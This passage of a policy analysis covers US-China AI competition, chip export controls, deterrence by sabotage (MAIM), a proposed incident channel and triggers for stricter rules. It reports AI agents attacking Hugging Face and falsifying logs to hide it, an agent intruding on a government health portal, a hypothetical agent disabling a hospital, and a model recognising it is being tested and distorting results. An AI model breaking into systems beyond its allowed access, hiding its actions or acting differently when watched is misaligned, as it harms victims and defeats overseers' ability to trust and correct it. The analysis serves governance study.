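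The Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies from China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At half capacity, 750 H100s could supply the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 in about two months, but they would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold at which California's frontier AI law starts to apply. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough compute to train a model like those of early 2025, but they will struggle to rent enough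 for a new frontier model.

The Commerce Department anticipated several ways around the limit. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips between them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers middlemen who train models for Chinese companies. If a data centre's operator will not identify its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the operator starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

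The rule still falls short of a ban. Officials will decide on licences case by case, and computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, is exempt. The rule also formally ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody had enforced. This removes a control that would have covered exports of advanced models' trained parameters as well as the hardware used to train them.

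Some of the burden of US chip controls falls on friendly countries. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration on 15 November, and a day later it was one of five countries, with Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, that need licences for advanced chips because of the risk of smuggling. Israel also signed the declaration. Under the new rule, factories and packaging firms anywhere need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the United States has cleared the designer, and companies headquartered in Israel cannot use one of the two routes to clearance. Those that have not already qualified by the other route face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

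It is hard to say how much of this is strategy. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) described a department scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. The rule also came out just as Trump set off to meet Xi, and Trump often threatens China over technology before such meetings. If he treats the controls as something to trade, he may give them up for concessions on soybeans or tariffs. Amodei wants to keep them because they protect the lead, and such a deal would give up part of it.

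### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei's first version in October 2024. He argued that if the West raced, China would race too, and both would neglect safety. He calls this a suicide race because he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. Whoever finished first would lose control of it and both countries would suffer, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

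His alternative is to build only what he calls tool AI, systems that people can control and that help with specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Each country would, out of self-interest, set safety standards for its own companies, as it does for medicines and aircraft. The United States and China could later align their standards and press other countries to follow. A company that wanted to build AGI would first have to show, in numbers, that the risk of losing control was tiny, much as jet engine makers must show how rarely their engines fail. Nobody knows how to calculate that risk, so his standard would amount to a ban for now.

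Tegmark and Amodei both believe that humans could lose control of AI, but they disagree about how likely this is if a careful developer is in the lead. A government that thinks loss of control is unlikely, and permanent dictatorship quite likely if China wins, could accept everything Tegmark writes about the dangers and still prefer to race. Tegmark's argument works best against people who think the two risks are about equally likely, or who have no plan for control. The events of 2026 have moved Amodei closer to Tegmark's position, and he now wants even the leading developers to go more slowly.

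Tegmark's account of China is weaker. For China to follow the United States in limiting itself to tool AI, its leaders would have to be worried enough about AGI to forgo it, or see no great advantage in being the only country to have it. Someone could also use a controllable research assistant to help design a system that nobody can control, so governments would have to monitor how people used tool AI as well as how companies built it.

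### Whether racing pays

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum address their argument to governments that care only about their own interests. They first accept that AGI would bring a decisive advantage and argue that racing to build it would still be a bad bet. The possible catastrophes they list include a takeover by misaligned AI, the misuse of obedient AI by a small group, a preventive war by a country that fears losing, the gradual breakdown of institutions under repeated shocks, and a slow transfer of power from people to machines. Alignment research directly addresses only the first, so a country that won the race with a perfectly obedient system could still face the others.

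They also dispute that racing helps safety research by producing better models to study. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Tests are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when the results are bad. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra despite its testers' doubts.

Their case against the prize depends on how suddenly the advantage arrives. A very advanced AI might defeat a country with today's models but gain little over a rival only slightly behind. In their illustration, a developer at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Keeping a wide gap is hard because catching up usually takes fewer resources than advancing.

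Followers can also steal the leader's models. In 2025, most experts put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where level five would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. A government that spent heavily on a lead without fixing this could lose that lead to theft. Companies could probably improve their security a great deal, but not within a few months.

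AI that rapidly improved itself might extend a country's lead faster than rivals could close it by copying or stealing the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid improvement would also be the hardest to control, and that a country that loses control of its AI has no advantage over anyone. So a decisive lead remains possible, but a country is most likely to win one in the same circumstances in which it is most likely to lose control.

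They then question whether anyone needs to race. Writing in 2025, they pointed out that governments had invested fairly little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many companies gave their models away. Part of this is out of date, since the US government now openly treats AI as a contest. But the Chinese officials who believe that takeoff is far off do not seem to think they are near the end of a race, so an American sprint might push China into racing.

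Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the pro-racing view with payoffs of 4 points for a country that races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 for holding back alone, so racing is always the better choice. They then cut the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the prize is doubtful, and the payoff for a two-sided race to 1, because of the added risks. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. In the strict sense they are right, since a country now does equally well by holding back if its rival does too. But if its rival races, it still does better by racing, 1 point against 0, so racing never leaves it worse off. These figures alone would not persuade a nervous government to hold back. It would also need a way to make its rival less likely to race, and for this the two philosophers turn to cooperation and, more hesitantly, to deterrence.

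### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known proposal for deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They reject leaving AI development alone because that would do nothing about misuse or loss of control. They doubt that states would keep to a moratorium they could not verify. They also oppose an American attempt at monopoly, since China would notice a giant secret project and try to stop it before it succeeded.

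Their argument begins with a rival's view that such a project could let the country behind it dominate everyone else, or that its builders could lose control and everyone might suffer. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), write that superintelligence would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". A government that believed this would have strong reasons to stop a rival from building it, whatever the rival said about its intentions.

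A government could try to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance in several ways. The mildest is espionage, to find out what the rival is doing. The next is covert sabotage, for example by an insider who corrupts a training run in a way that looks like an ordinary fault. The government could then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply and, if those failed, missile strikes. The final step is a wider conflict. Since each side knows that the other can do these things, neither attempts a bid for dominance that it expects to fail. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

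To maintain this arrangement, states would have to make clear which actions would provoke which response, and build their data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. They would also have to let rivals see enough to tell an ordinary AI service from a bid for superintelligence. Deterrence would not work on terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues also propose export controls strict enough for governments to know where every advanced chip is.

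Under mutual assured destruction, the nuclear model for MAIM, a country retaliates after an attack that nobody could miss, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival finishes developing its AI, relying on whatever its spies have found out. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is among those who doubt that the nuclear parallel holds.

MAIM also fits badly with the strategy of staying ahead. Under MAIM the leader is the most likely target, so a longer lead brings more danger. Amodei wants American companies to protect their models against spies, while MAIM, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, requires each country's projects to stay visible and vulnerable to the other country. The United States could not fully pursue both strategies.

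### Detection and red lines

A state can deter a rival's AI project only if it can detect it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argued that detection is harder than the deterrence proposal suggests. Satellites can find a large data centre but not a better training method, and a data centre that runs a search engine may look identical to one used to attempt superintelligence. A government that watches only the buildings could miss the real project or attack the wrong one.

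The problem would get worse with time, because the compute needed for a given result keeps falling and developers may eventually not need large data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage to slow AI development but not to stop it permanently. Similarly, the computer worm Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them.

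Deterrence also needs red lines, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the conditions for them to work. A red line must be clear and observable, and the other side must know about it. The state that draws it must be able and willing to carry out its threat, and the consequences must be severe enough to change the other side's mind. One possible line is training a model with some advanced level of hacking ability. But a developer may not find out that its model can hack that well until after training it, when the developer has already crossed the line.

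Automated AI research would be a more natural line, because a bid for dominance would probably depend on it. But automated research has no obvious starting point. Amodei dates the acceleration to the summer of 2026, and China is not publicly known to have responded with sabotage. The most likely explanation is that Chinese leaders did not see that summer as the start of a bid for dominance. Threats of sabotage cannot work between governments that disagree about whether such a bid has begun.

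Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to such critics by arguing that deterrence is better than the alternatives. The comparison is partly fair, because a treaty would also need observable limits, and a government that raced would also have to guess at its rival's progress. But a mistaken guess is more dangerous under MAIM, where it could lead to an attack, than under a treaty, where an inspector's mistake leads to an argument.

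### Escalation

Covert sabotage and cyberattacks are the least dangerous ways to enforce a red line, but they may also be the first to stop working. Governments and companies will guard the most important projects more closely, and AI systems may find and repair weaknesses faster than attackers can use them. Even in wartime, cyberattacks have rarely done severe, well-aimed damage. If both methods fail, a government would have to rely on missiles to keep its threat credible.

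Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how deterrence could go wrong. One country starts to hide its AI work, and its rival wrongly concludes that a particular data centre is training the most advanced system yet. The rival fires missiles at the data centre, starting a war between two nuclear powers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also calls the destruction of data centres a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China.

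Leaders may be too afraid of this to follow through, and rivals who sense their fear will not be deterred. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises this problem and partly answers it by arguing that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce restraint on others. This is plausible for countries that have already agreed to slow down, but less convincing for MAIM, which is supposed to work without such an agreement.

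A leader could make an attack less likely by showing that it would not use AI to dominate anyone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines ways to do this, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern a model's behaviour, or making sacrifices that a government bent on domination would avoid. But rivals know that a government can rewrite a model's instructions after it has won.

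Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not dismiss deterrence, because racing also makes war more likely and they cannot tell which danger is greater. Deterrence might give researchers more time, though states that sabotage each other might also train their AI systems to seek power over their enemies. Deterrence is easiest to defend as an emergency measure, when a government has good evidence that a rival is close to gaining a decisive advantage or causing a catastrophe, and has no better way to stop that rival.

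### Giving more states the power to act

Hendrycks and colleagues focus mainly on the great powers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put the same threat into law and have a whole coalition make it. The phrase "other means at their disposal" is vague, but their notes explain that after diplomacy has failed, members could take "Protective Actions" against a state that was building superintelligence, including narrowly targeted airstrikes. They prefer to write this down because a clear threat deters better and because the text can also limit the use of force, which should serve only to prevent superintelligence and should stop once the danger is gone.

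A violator would find it harder to bribe or intimidate a coalition than a single rival, and smaller countries would not have to rely on Washington and Beijing to police each other. But the more states are able to act, the more likely it is that one will act by mistake. If each of ten states independently had a 2% chance per year of launching an attack on false evidence, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 18%.

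Most states could not use the power against the countries that matter most. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 to keep its enemies from getting nuclear weapons, and neither country could strike back with comparable force. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could bring far heavier retaliation. In practice, the coalition's smaller members could threaten other small states or join an operation led by a great power. That might be enough while only the United States and China have frontier developers, provided they agree. *The Closing Window* predicts that coordination will become harder if AI development spreads to more countries, or if fewer of them side clearly with either power.

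## The case for limited safeguards between rivals, and the US–China talks

A slowdown would leave the United States and China depending on each other's restraint, and threats of sabotage could lead them into war. A more modest option is to keep competing and agree only on safeguards against a few dangers that would hurt them both. The two governments have been trying this since May 2026, although they have put very little in writing.

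### Competing within agreed limits

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, set out this view in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. "We should harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China," he said, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. He also said they would have to manage new kinds of risk as AI advanced, which leaves room for more cooperation later, but nothing on his list would make either country develop AI more slowly.

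Rivals can agree on limited safeguards without much trust, because some accidents and crimes would harm both of them. Both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). China would not fall behind the United States by helping to stop such groups, whereas a country that keeps a promise to slow down falls behind if its rival cheats.

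The argument is weaker for military AI and mass surveillance, which The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions as possible flashpoints. An army that decides faster than its enemy has an advantage, so each government has reason to want exceptions for itself.

Bessent also ties the talks to the American lead. In May he said he did not think there would be discussions with China about AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more leeway to approve talks. If they are right, limited safeguards partly depend on the US staying ahead, so they are not a full alternative to it. American interest in the talks might fade as China catches up, and by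 then an accident in either country could be more dangerous.

### What Chinese officials want

Xi Jinping said at the White House on 24 September that humans must keep control of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump hails 'great friendship' as Xi ugres US, China to keep AI* (2026), and he said it again in Shenzhen in November. China's Global AI Governance Initiative used nearly the same words in October 2023, before these talks.

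Chinese officials do not take this to mean anyone should slow down. When they mention governing AI, they usually mention promoting it in the same sentence. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in May that the two countries should work together "to promote the development and improve the governance of AI", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). His colleague Mao Ning paired the two similarly on 16 November, when a journalist asked about the new Pax Silica declaration. She called AI the common wealth of humanity and said countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed circles around it, according to 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

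In these statements Chinese officials do not propose or discuss limiting the pace of development. The Global Times's hostile reaction to Amodei's essay in September is a better guide to how they would probably receive such a proposal. Their attitude could change if Chinese developers caught up or had a serious accident of their own.

Taken literally, though, Xi's phrase would put a condition on development. If AI must always remain under human control, a developer should not build its next model unless it can show that it can control it. Altman and Brockman proposed a similar limit in November. Chinese officials have not drawn this conclusion in public, but an American negotiator could ask them whether they accept it.

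Beijing and Washington also disagree about who should write the rules. Bessent said in May that the United States would "put in U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world". Guo explained in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel and regards its talks with the Americans as one of several other channels. This disagreement would matter a good deal for common standards, but little for an incident channel, which needs only two parties.

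### From Geneva to Beijing

The US and Chinese governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them in California. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second session took place before Biden left office.

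Biden and Xi got further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make because neither country had an obvious reason to let a machine launch its missiles. It also didn't cover the warning systems that inform the decision. If a president ordered a launch because an AI system had mistaken a satellite for a missile, that would still count as human control under the statement. Even so, this is the only commitment about military AI that both governments have publicly confirmed.

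Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), they agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and to support each other as hosts of the APEC summit in Shenzhen and the G20 summit in Miami. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that they had also agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* said that AI was lightly discussed and that neither government's account mentioned the wider contest over technology. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that future meetings would be about managing tensions and limiting risks, and that the core conflicts would remain.

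Trade negotiators now handle the AI talks, which diplomats and technology officials handled in Geneva. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai saw a practical reason for the change, since many rounds of tariff talks had given the trade teams a regular and fairly stable channel. The analysts also expected AI discussions to drift towards trade matters such as export controls. Trade officials meet whether or not they have AI matters to discuss, so the talks are less likely to lapse as they did after Geneva. But these officials know less about what an escaped agent can do than about tariffs, and because their job is to bargain, they might treat an accident warning as something to exchange for trade concessions such as soybean purchases.

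### The Washington summit and the name of the dialogue

Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, met in the United States on the weekend before Xi's September visit for the first AI session of Trump's presidency. The Chinese commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). That description is accurate but leaves out the earlier AI talks in Geneva. Bessent focused on an incident channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI accidents or attacks, and the two presidents approved one a few days later.

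Each government then published its own account of the summit. Berkowitz (2026) reported the American version in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and The Straits Times quoted the Chinese foreign ministry's.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
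| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

The White House added that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a claim that also appears in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese ministry wrote "AI" in its own text, and the state news agency Xinhua was still using that term in November. Trump said on 20 November that Xi likes "super intelligence", but Xi's government has not adopted the term for the dialogue.

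The accounts differ on the name of the talks but agree on what the two sides will discuss, which is mostly dangers that already exist, such as hacking. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence in the researchers' sense, so a reader who sees the talks called a superintelligence dialogue might think the two powers are negotiating about the final stages of AI development.

The difference could also cause trouble in a binding agreement. If the English text covered "SI incidents" and the Chinese text covered AI incidents, a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent. Negotiators could prevent this by defining the term in one sentence. It would be harder for them to discuss actual superintelligence, since the American government now uses the word for AI in general.

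### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Both governments confirm that they discussed the risks of AI and want to keep doing so. Beyond that, the public record is mainly statements by individuals. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This was his own appeal, and the Chinese account does not present it as a joint commitment. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, but the account does not mention AI as part of it.

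The incident channel seems to have advanced little. Bessent had spoken on 10 November as if the two sides had already agreed to set it up. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described only an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism, whose scope and operation remained unclear.

Bessent made a much bigger claim the day after the meeting, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that neither government mentioned such an agreement in a written statement after the talks. Xinhua's account of the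 meeting does not mention military decisions.

Bessent may well have described the conversation correctly. Leaders often leave understandings unwritten, and this one would fit both Xi's usual phrase and the Lima statement. But the Chinese government could deny the understanding without contradicting anything it has published.

It is also unclear what the leaders agreed to, because Bessent gave two versions in the same interview. The other version was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A commander who approved an attack and let AI choose every target would comply with this version but violate the broader one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that, unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders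 under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The human required by Bessent's second version might then do no more than approve them.

Some news outlets also reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The claim comes from an interview Trump gave NBC on the day of the meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", and then admitting that "we didn't get into the definition". The exact wording is uncertain, but Trump repeated the substance at the White House on 20 November: "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails." According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries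 would negotiate them.

The headline therefore overstates what happened. Trump has announced an intention to agree on guardrails, and Xinhua's account does not mention any. His announcement still matters somewhat, because in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead, and he now says the technology "may be too super".

### The November session and the Miami summit

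The two governments scheduled the dialogue's next session for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Their teams had discussed the agenda and participants beforehand, online and in person. There seems to be no public confirmation that the session took place or of what it achieved.

Trump and Xi also planned to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. In July, sources had already described the summit as a backdrop for a Trump–Xi meeting, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026).

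The new American chip rule was an early test of whether the talks could survive a quarrel. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rule violated the two leaders' understandings. Yet on 24 November it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and other minerals that chipmakers need, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Letting the pause lapse would have been an easy way to retaliate. Nvidia had just brought back Jensen Huang, who favours selling chips to China, as its chief executive. This may have encouraged the extension, though there is no evidence that it did. China apparently values the relationship enough to wait for now.

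In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the negotiators should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would go beyond Bessent's exchange of testing methods. A common list of duties would be the beginning of minimum standards, whereas two governments that only compare their tests can still let every company ignore the results.

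### How an incident channel would work

Journalists have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Setting up the line is easier than making sure officials learn of the accidents they would use it to report. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home.

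Existing laws only partly meet this need. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is far too long for a warning abroad, and the reports go to a state agency, while the federal government would presumably run the channel. A deadline also doesn't help until the company knows what has happened. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been Chinese, the American government would have had nothing to report until a week after the attack ended.

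The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. A repeat of the Hugging Face attack on a Chinese company would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. If the threshold is low, officials might get more minor reports than they can handle and companies would resist, but a high threshold could delay a warning until after the damage.

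Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to report an accident, because silence could make it look like an attack, but it is very unlikely to report an operation by its own spies. So the channel would serve mainly for accidents and for attacks by criminals. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. The channel should probably have two thresholds, a low one for routine messages between technicians and a high one for urgent alerts.

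Neither Triolo's threshold nor Chan's would cover an accident that stayed inside one country. Suppose a Chinese developer lost control of a model on its own servers for a day, but the model harmed nobody in the United States and entered no American system. American developers working on similar models would still badly need to know about it. A channel meant for the final stages of AI development would have to include such near misses, which are the incidents companies would be least willing to disclose.

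Someone also has to answer the messages, and Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff in either existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. They would need a common format for reports and permission to send one without first consulting a minister. They should also exchange test messages to make sure someone will be there to read the first real alert.

In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Technicians who are used to talking to each other may answer more quickly than ministers, but they will still obey if their leaders order them not to reply.

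Finally, the two sides would have to protect what they tell each other. Triolo believes that whether the channel lasts depends on this. A useful warning includes how the agent got in and what it did, but those details may expose an unrepaired software flaw or something about how a company builds its models. The governments could agree in advance on the minimum that a warning must contain, and promise not to use the information for espionage or as grounds for sanctions. Neither could check that the other kept this promise, so their early warnings would probably be vague.

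### An example: a disabled hospital

Chan's example of a serious incident is an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American company is testing an agent overnight and a configuration error gives it internet access. The agent breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu to use its computers and, in the process, locks the staff out of patient records. Doctors have to postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere.

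Without a channel, Chinese investigators who found a skilled intrusion from American servers could not easily tell whether a company had made a mistake or an intelligence agency had attacked. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". If China retaliated against an American network, officials in Washington who had never heard of the hospital would take it for an unprovoked attack.

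With a channel, the company would detect the agent's outside connections through its monitoring, stop the agent and report to an American agency within hours. The officer on duty there would see that the agent had entered a foreign hospital and put patients at risk, which is above any plausible threshold. She would send her Chinese counterpart the network addresses the agent had used, the times of the intrusion and a list of the accounts it had created. She would add that the company had shut the agent down and that the US government had not ordered the operation. The Chinese staff would pass the technical details to the hospital, which could block the connections and restore its records from a backup. Over the following days, the Americans would send a fuller explanation, and the Chinese would search for any copies of the agent that were still running.

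The hospital would benefit first, since it would recover sooner. China would also have some reason to believe the American explanation, because attackers do not usually help their victims to shut them out. But a government could launch a deliberate attack, learn what it wanted and then report an accident. The company's records might also be wrong. The agents in the Hugging Face case tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to VOA. China would therefore want to compare the warning with the hospital's own records. The channel would work best if the Americans sent the warning before China had found the intruder.

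A milder version has already happened. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its government health data portals. As an American ally, Australia could assume that the intrusion was a mistake, but China would be slower to do so.

### Talks without obligations

One objection is that neither government has promised anything in writing that would require a company to change its behaviour. Several people who follow the talks closely do not expect them to go further. Chan considers any kind of arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work at the National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may already be near the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

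The talks also do not address the pace of development, which people who fear the final stages consider the more serious failing. Better tests before release would not prevent accidents inside a company, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and only if someone can still fix it. In the hospital example, the company can switch the agent off. If it could not, the American officer could do little more than tell her Chinese counterpart about the problem. The dialogue has so far produced nothing that would satisfy critics in Congress such as Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who want legislators to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

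Defenders of the talks accept most of this but argue that the two governments are building habits a later agreement would need. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for further cooperation, and McGuire sees some value in the dialogue as a way to build confidence. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they "build enough institutional capacity" for officials to settle disputes without their presidents.

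The Cold War gives this argument some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other of accidents that might involve a nuclear detonation, and in 1972 they signed the first SALT agreements. But the accident agreement came out of the SALT negotiations, which had been under way since 1969, so the two sides were already trying to limit their weapons when they agreed to report accidents. Trump and Xi are not trying to limit AI, so there is less reason to expect that an incident channel will lead to anything bigger.

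Any habits that officials formed at the Geneva AI talks disappeared with the Biden administration, and two years later their successors had to start almost from nothing. The present talks have a better chance of lasting because they are tied to trade negotiations that both governments want for other reasons, but they are slow. If the two sides meet every two months, they will hold three to six sessions in the 6–12 months that Amodei gave in September for AI agents to become capable of taking over the internet.

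On balance the talks are worth having, because they take little effort and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The main risk is that governments treat them as enough. The talks will help with a later slowdown only if the officials produce something that can be used in it. A written definition of a serious AI incident would be the best start, since an agreement to tighten the rules after such an incident would need the same definition.

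## Whether governments could agree when extra care is due and what it requires

An agreement on the final stages would need an observable condition that triggers stricter requirements and a minimum standard that sets out what they are. A serious accident would be the simplest trigger because it would be hard to deny, but it would come too late if the damage from the first one could not be undone. Governments would do better with a measure that rises before the danger does, that outsiders can check, and that developers cannot easily keep low on purpose.

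### Training compute

Legislators have mostly used training compute so far to decide when extra care is due. California's frontier AI law starts to apply at 10²⁶ FLOP, the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set its limit lower still. A developer has to reserve thousands of chips for a large training run, so it knows before it starts whether it will exceed the threshold. An inspector who knows how many chips the company used, and for how long, can roughly check the figure afterwards.

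Compute is a poor guide to danger, though, and it gets worse as training methods improve. The threshold would therefore lose its value fastest when AI was speeding up those improvements, which is the period governments wanted it for. If AI doubled their pace, the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and within two years a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with little more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

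Anthropic's recent progress shows that monitoring only the size of training runs can miss an acceleration in AI development. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining the company, estimated that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

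*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can also improve a model repeatedly after its main training run. A limit on single runs would miss much of this later work. Regulators can still use compute to decide which companies to supervise, but not to tell when the final stages have begun.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

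A government could instead act when a model proves able to do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. This trigger comes closest to what governments fear, and it covers small, efficient models as well as large ones.

A test's result depends on who runs it and how hard they try. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could give its model few attempts and poor tools, then truthfully report that the model had failed. A model can also distort the result if it recognises that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra did about half the time. Failing a hacking test may therefore reflect only careless testing, even though passing one proves that the model can hack.

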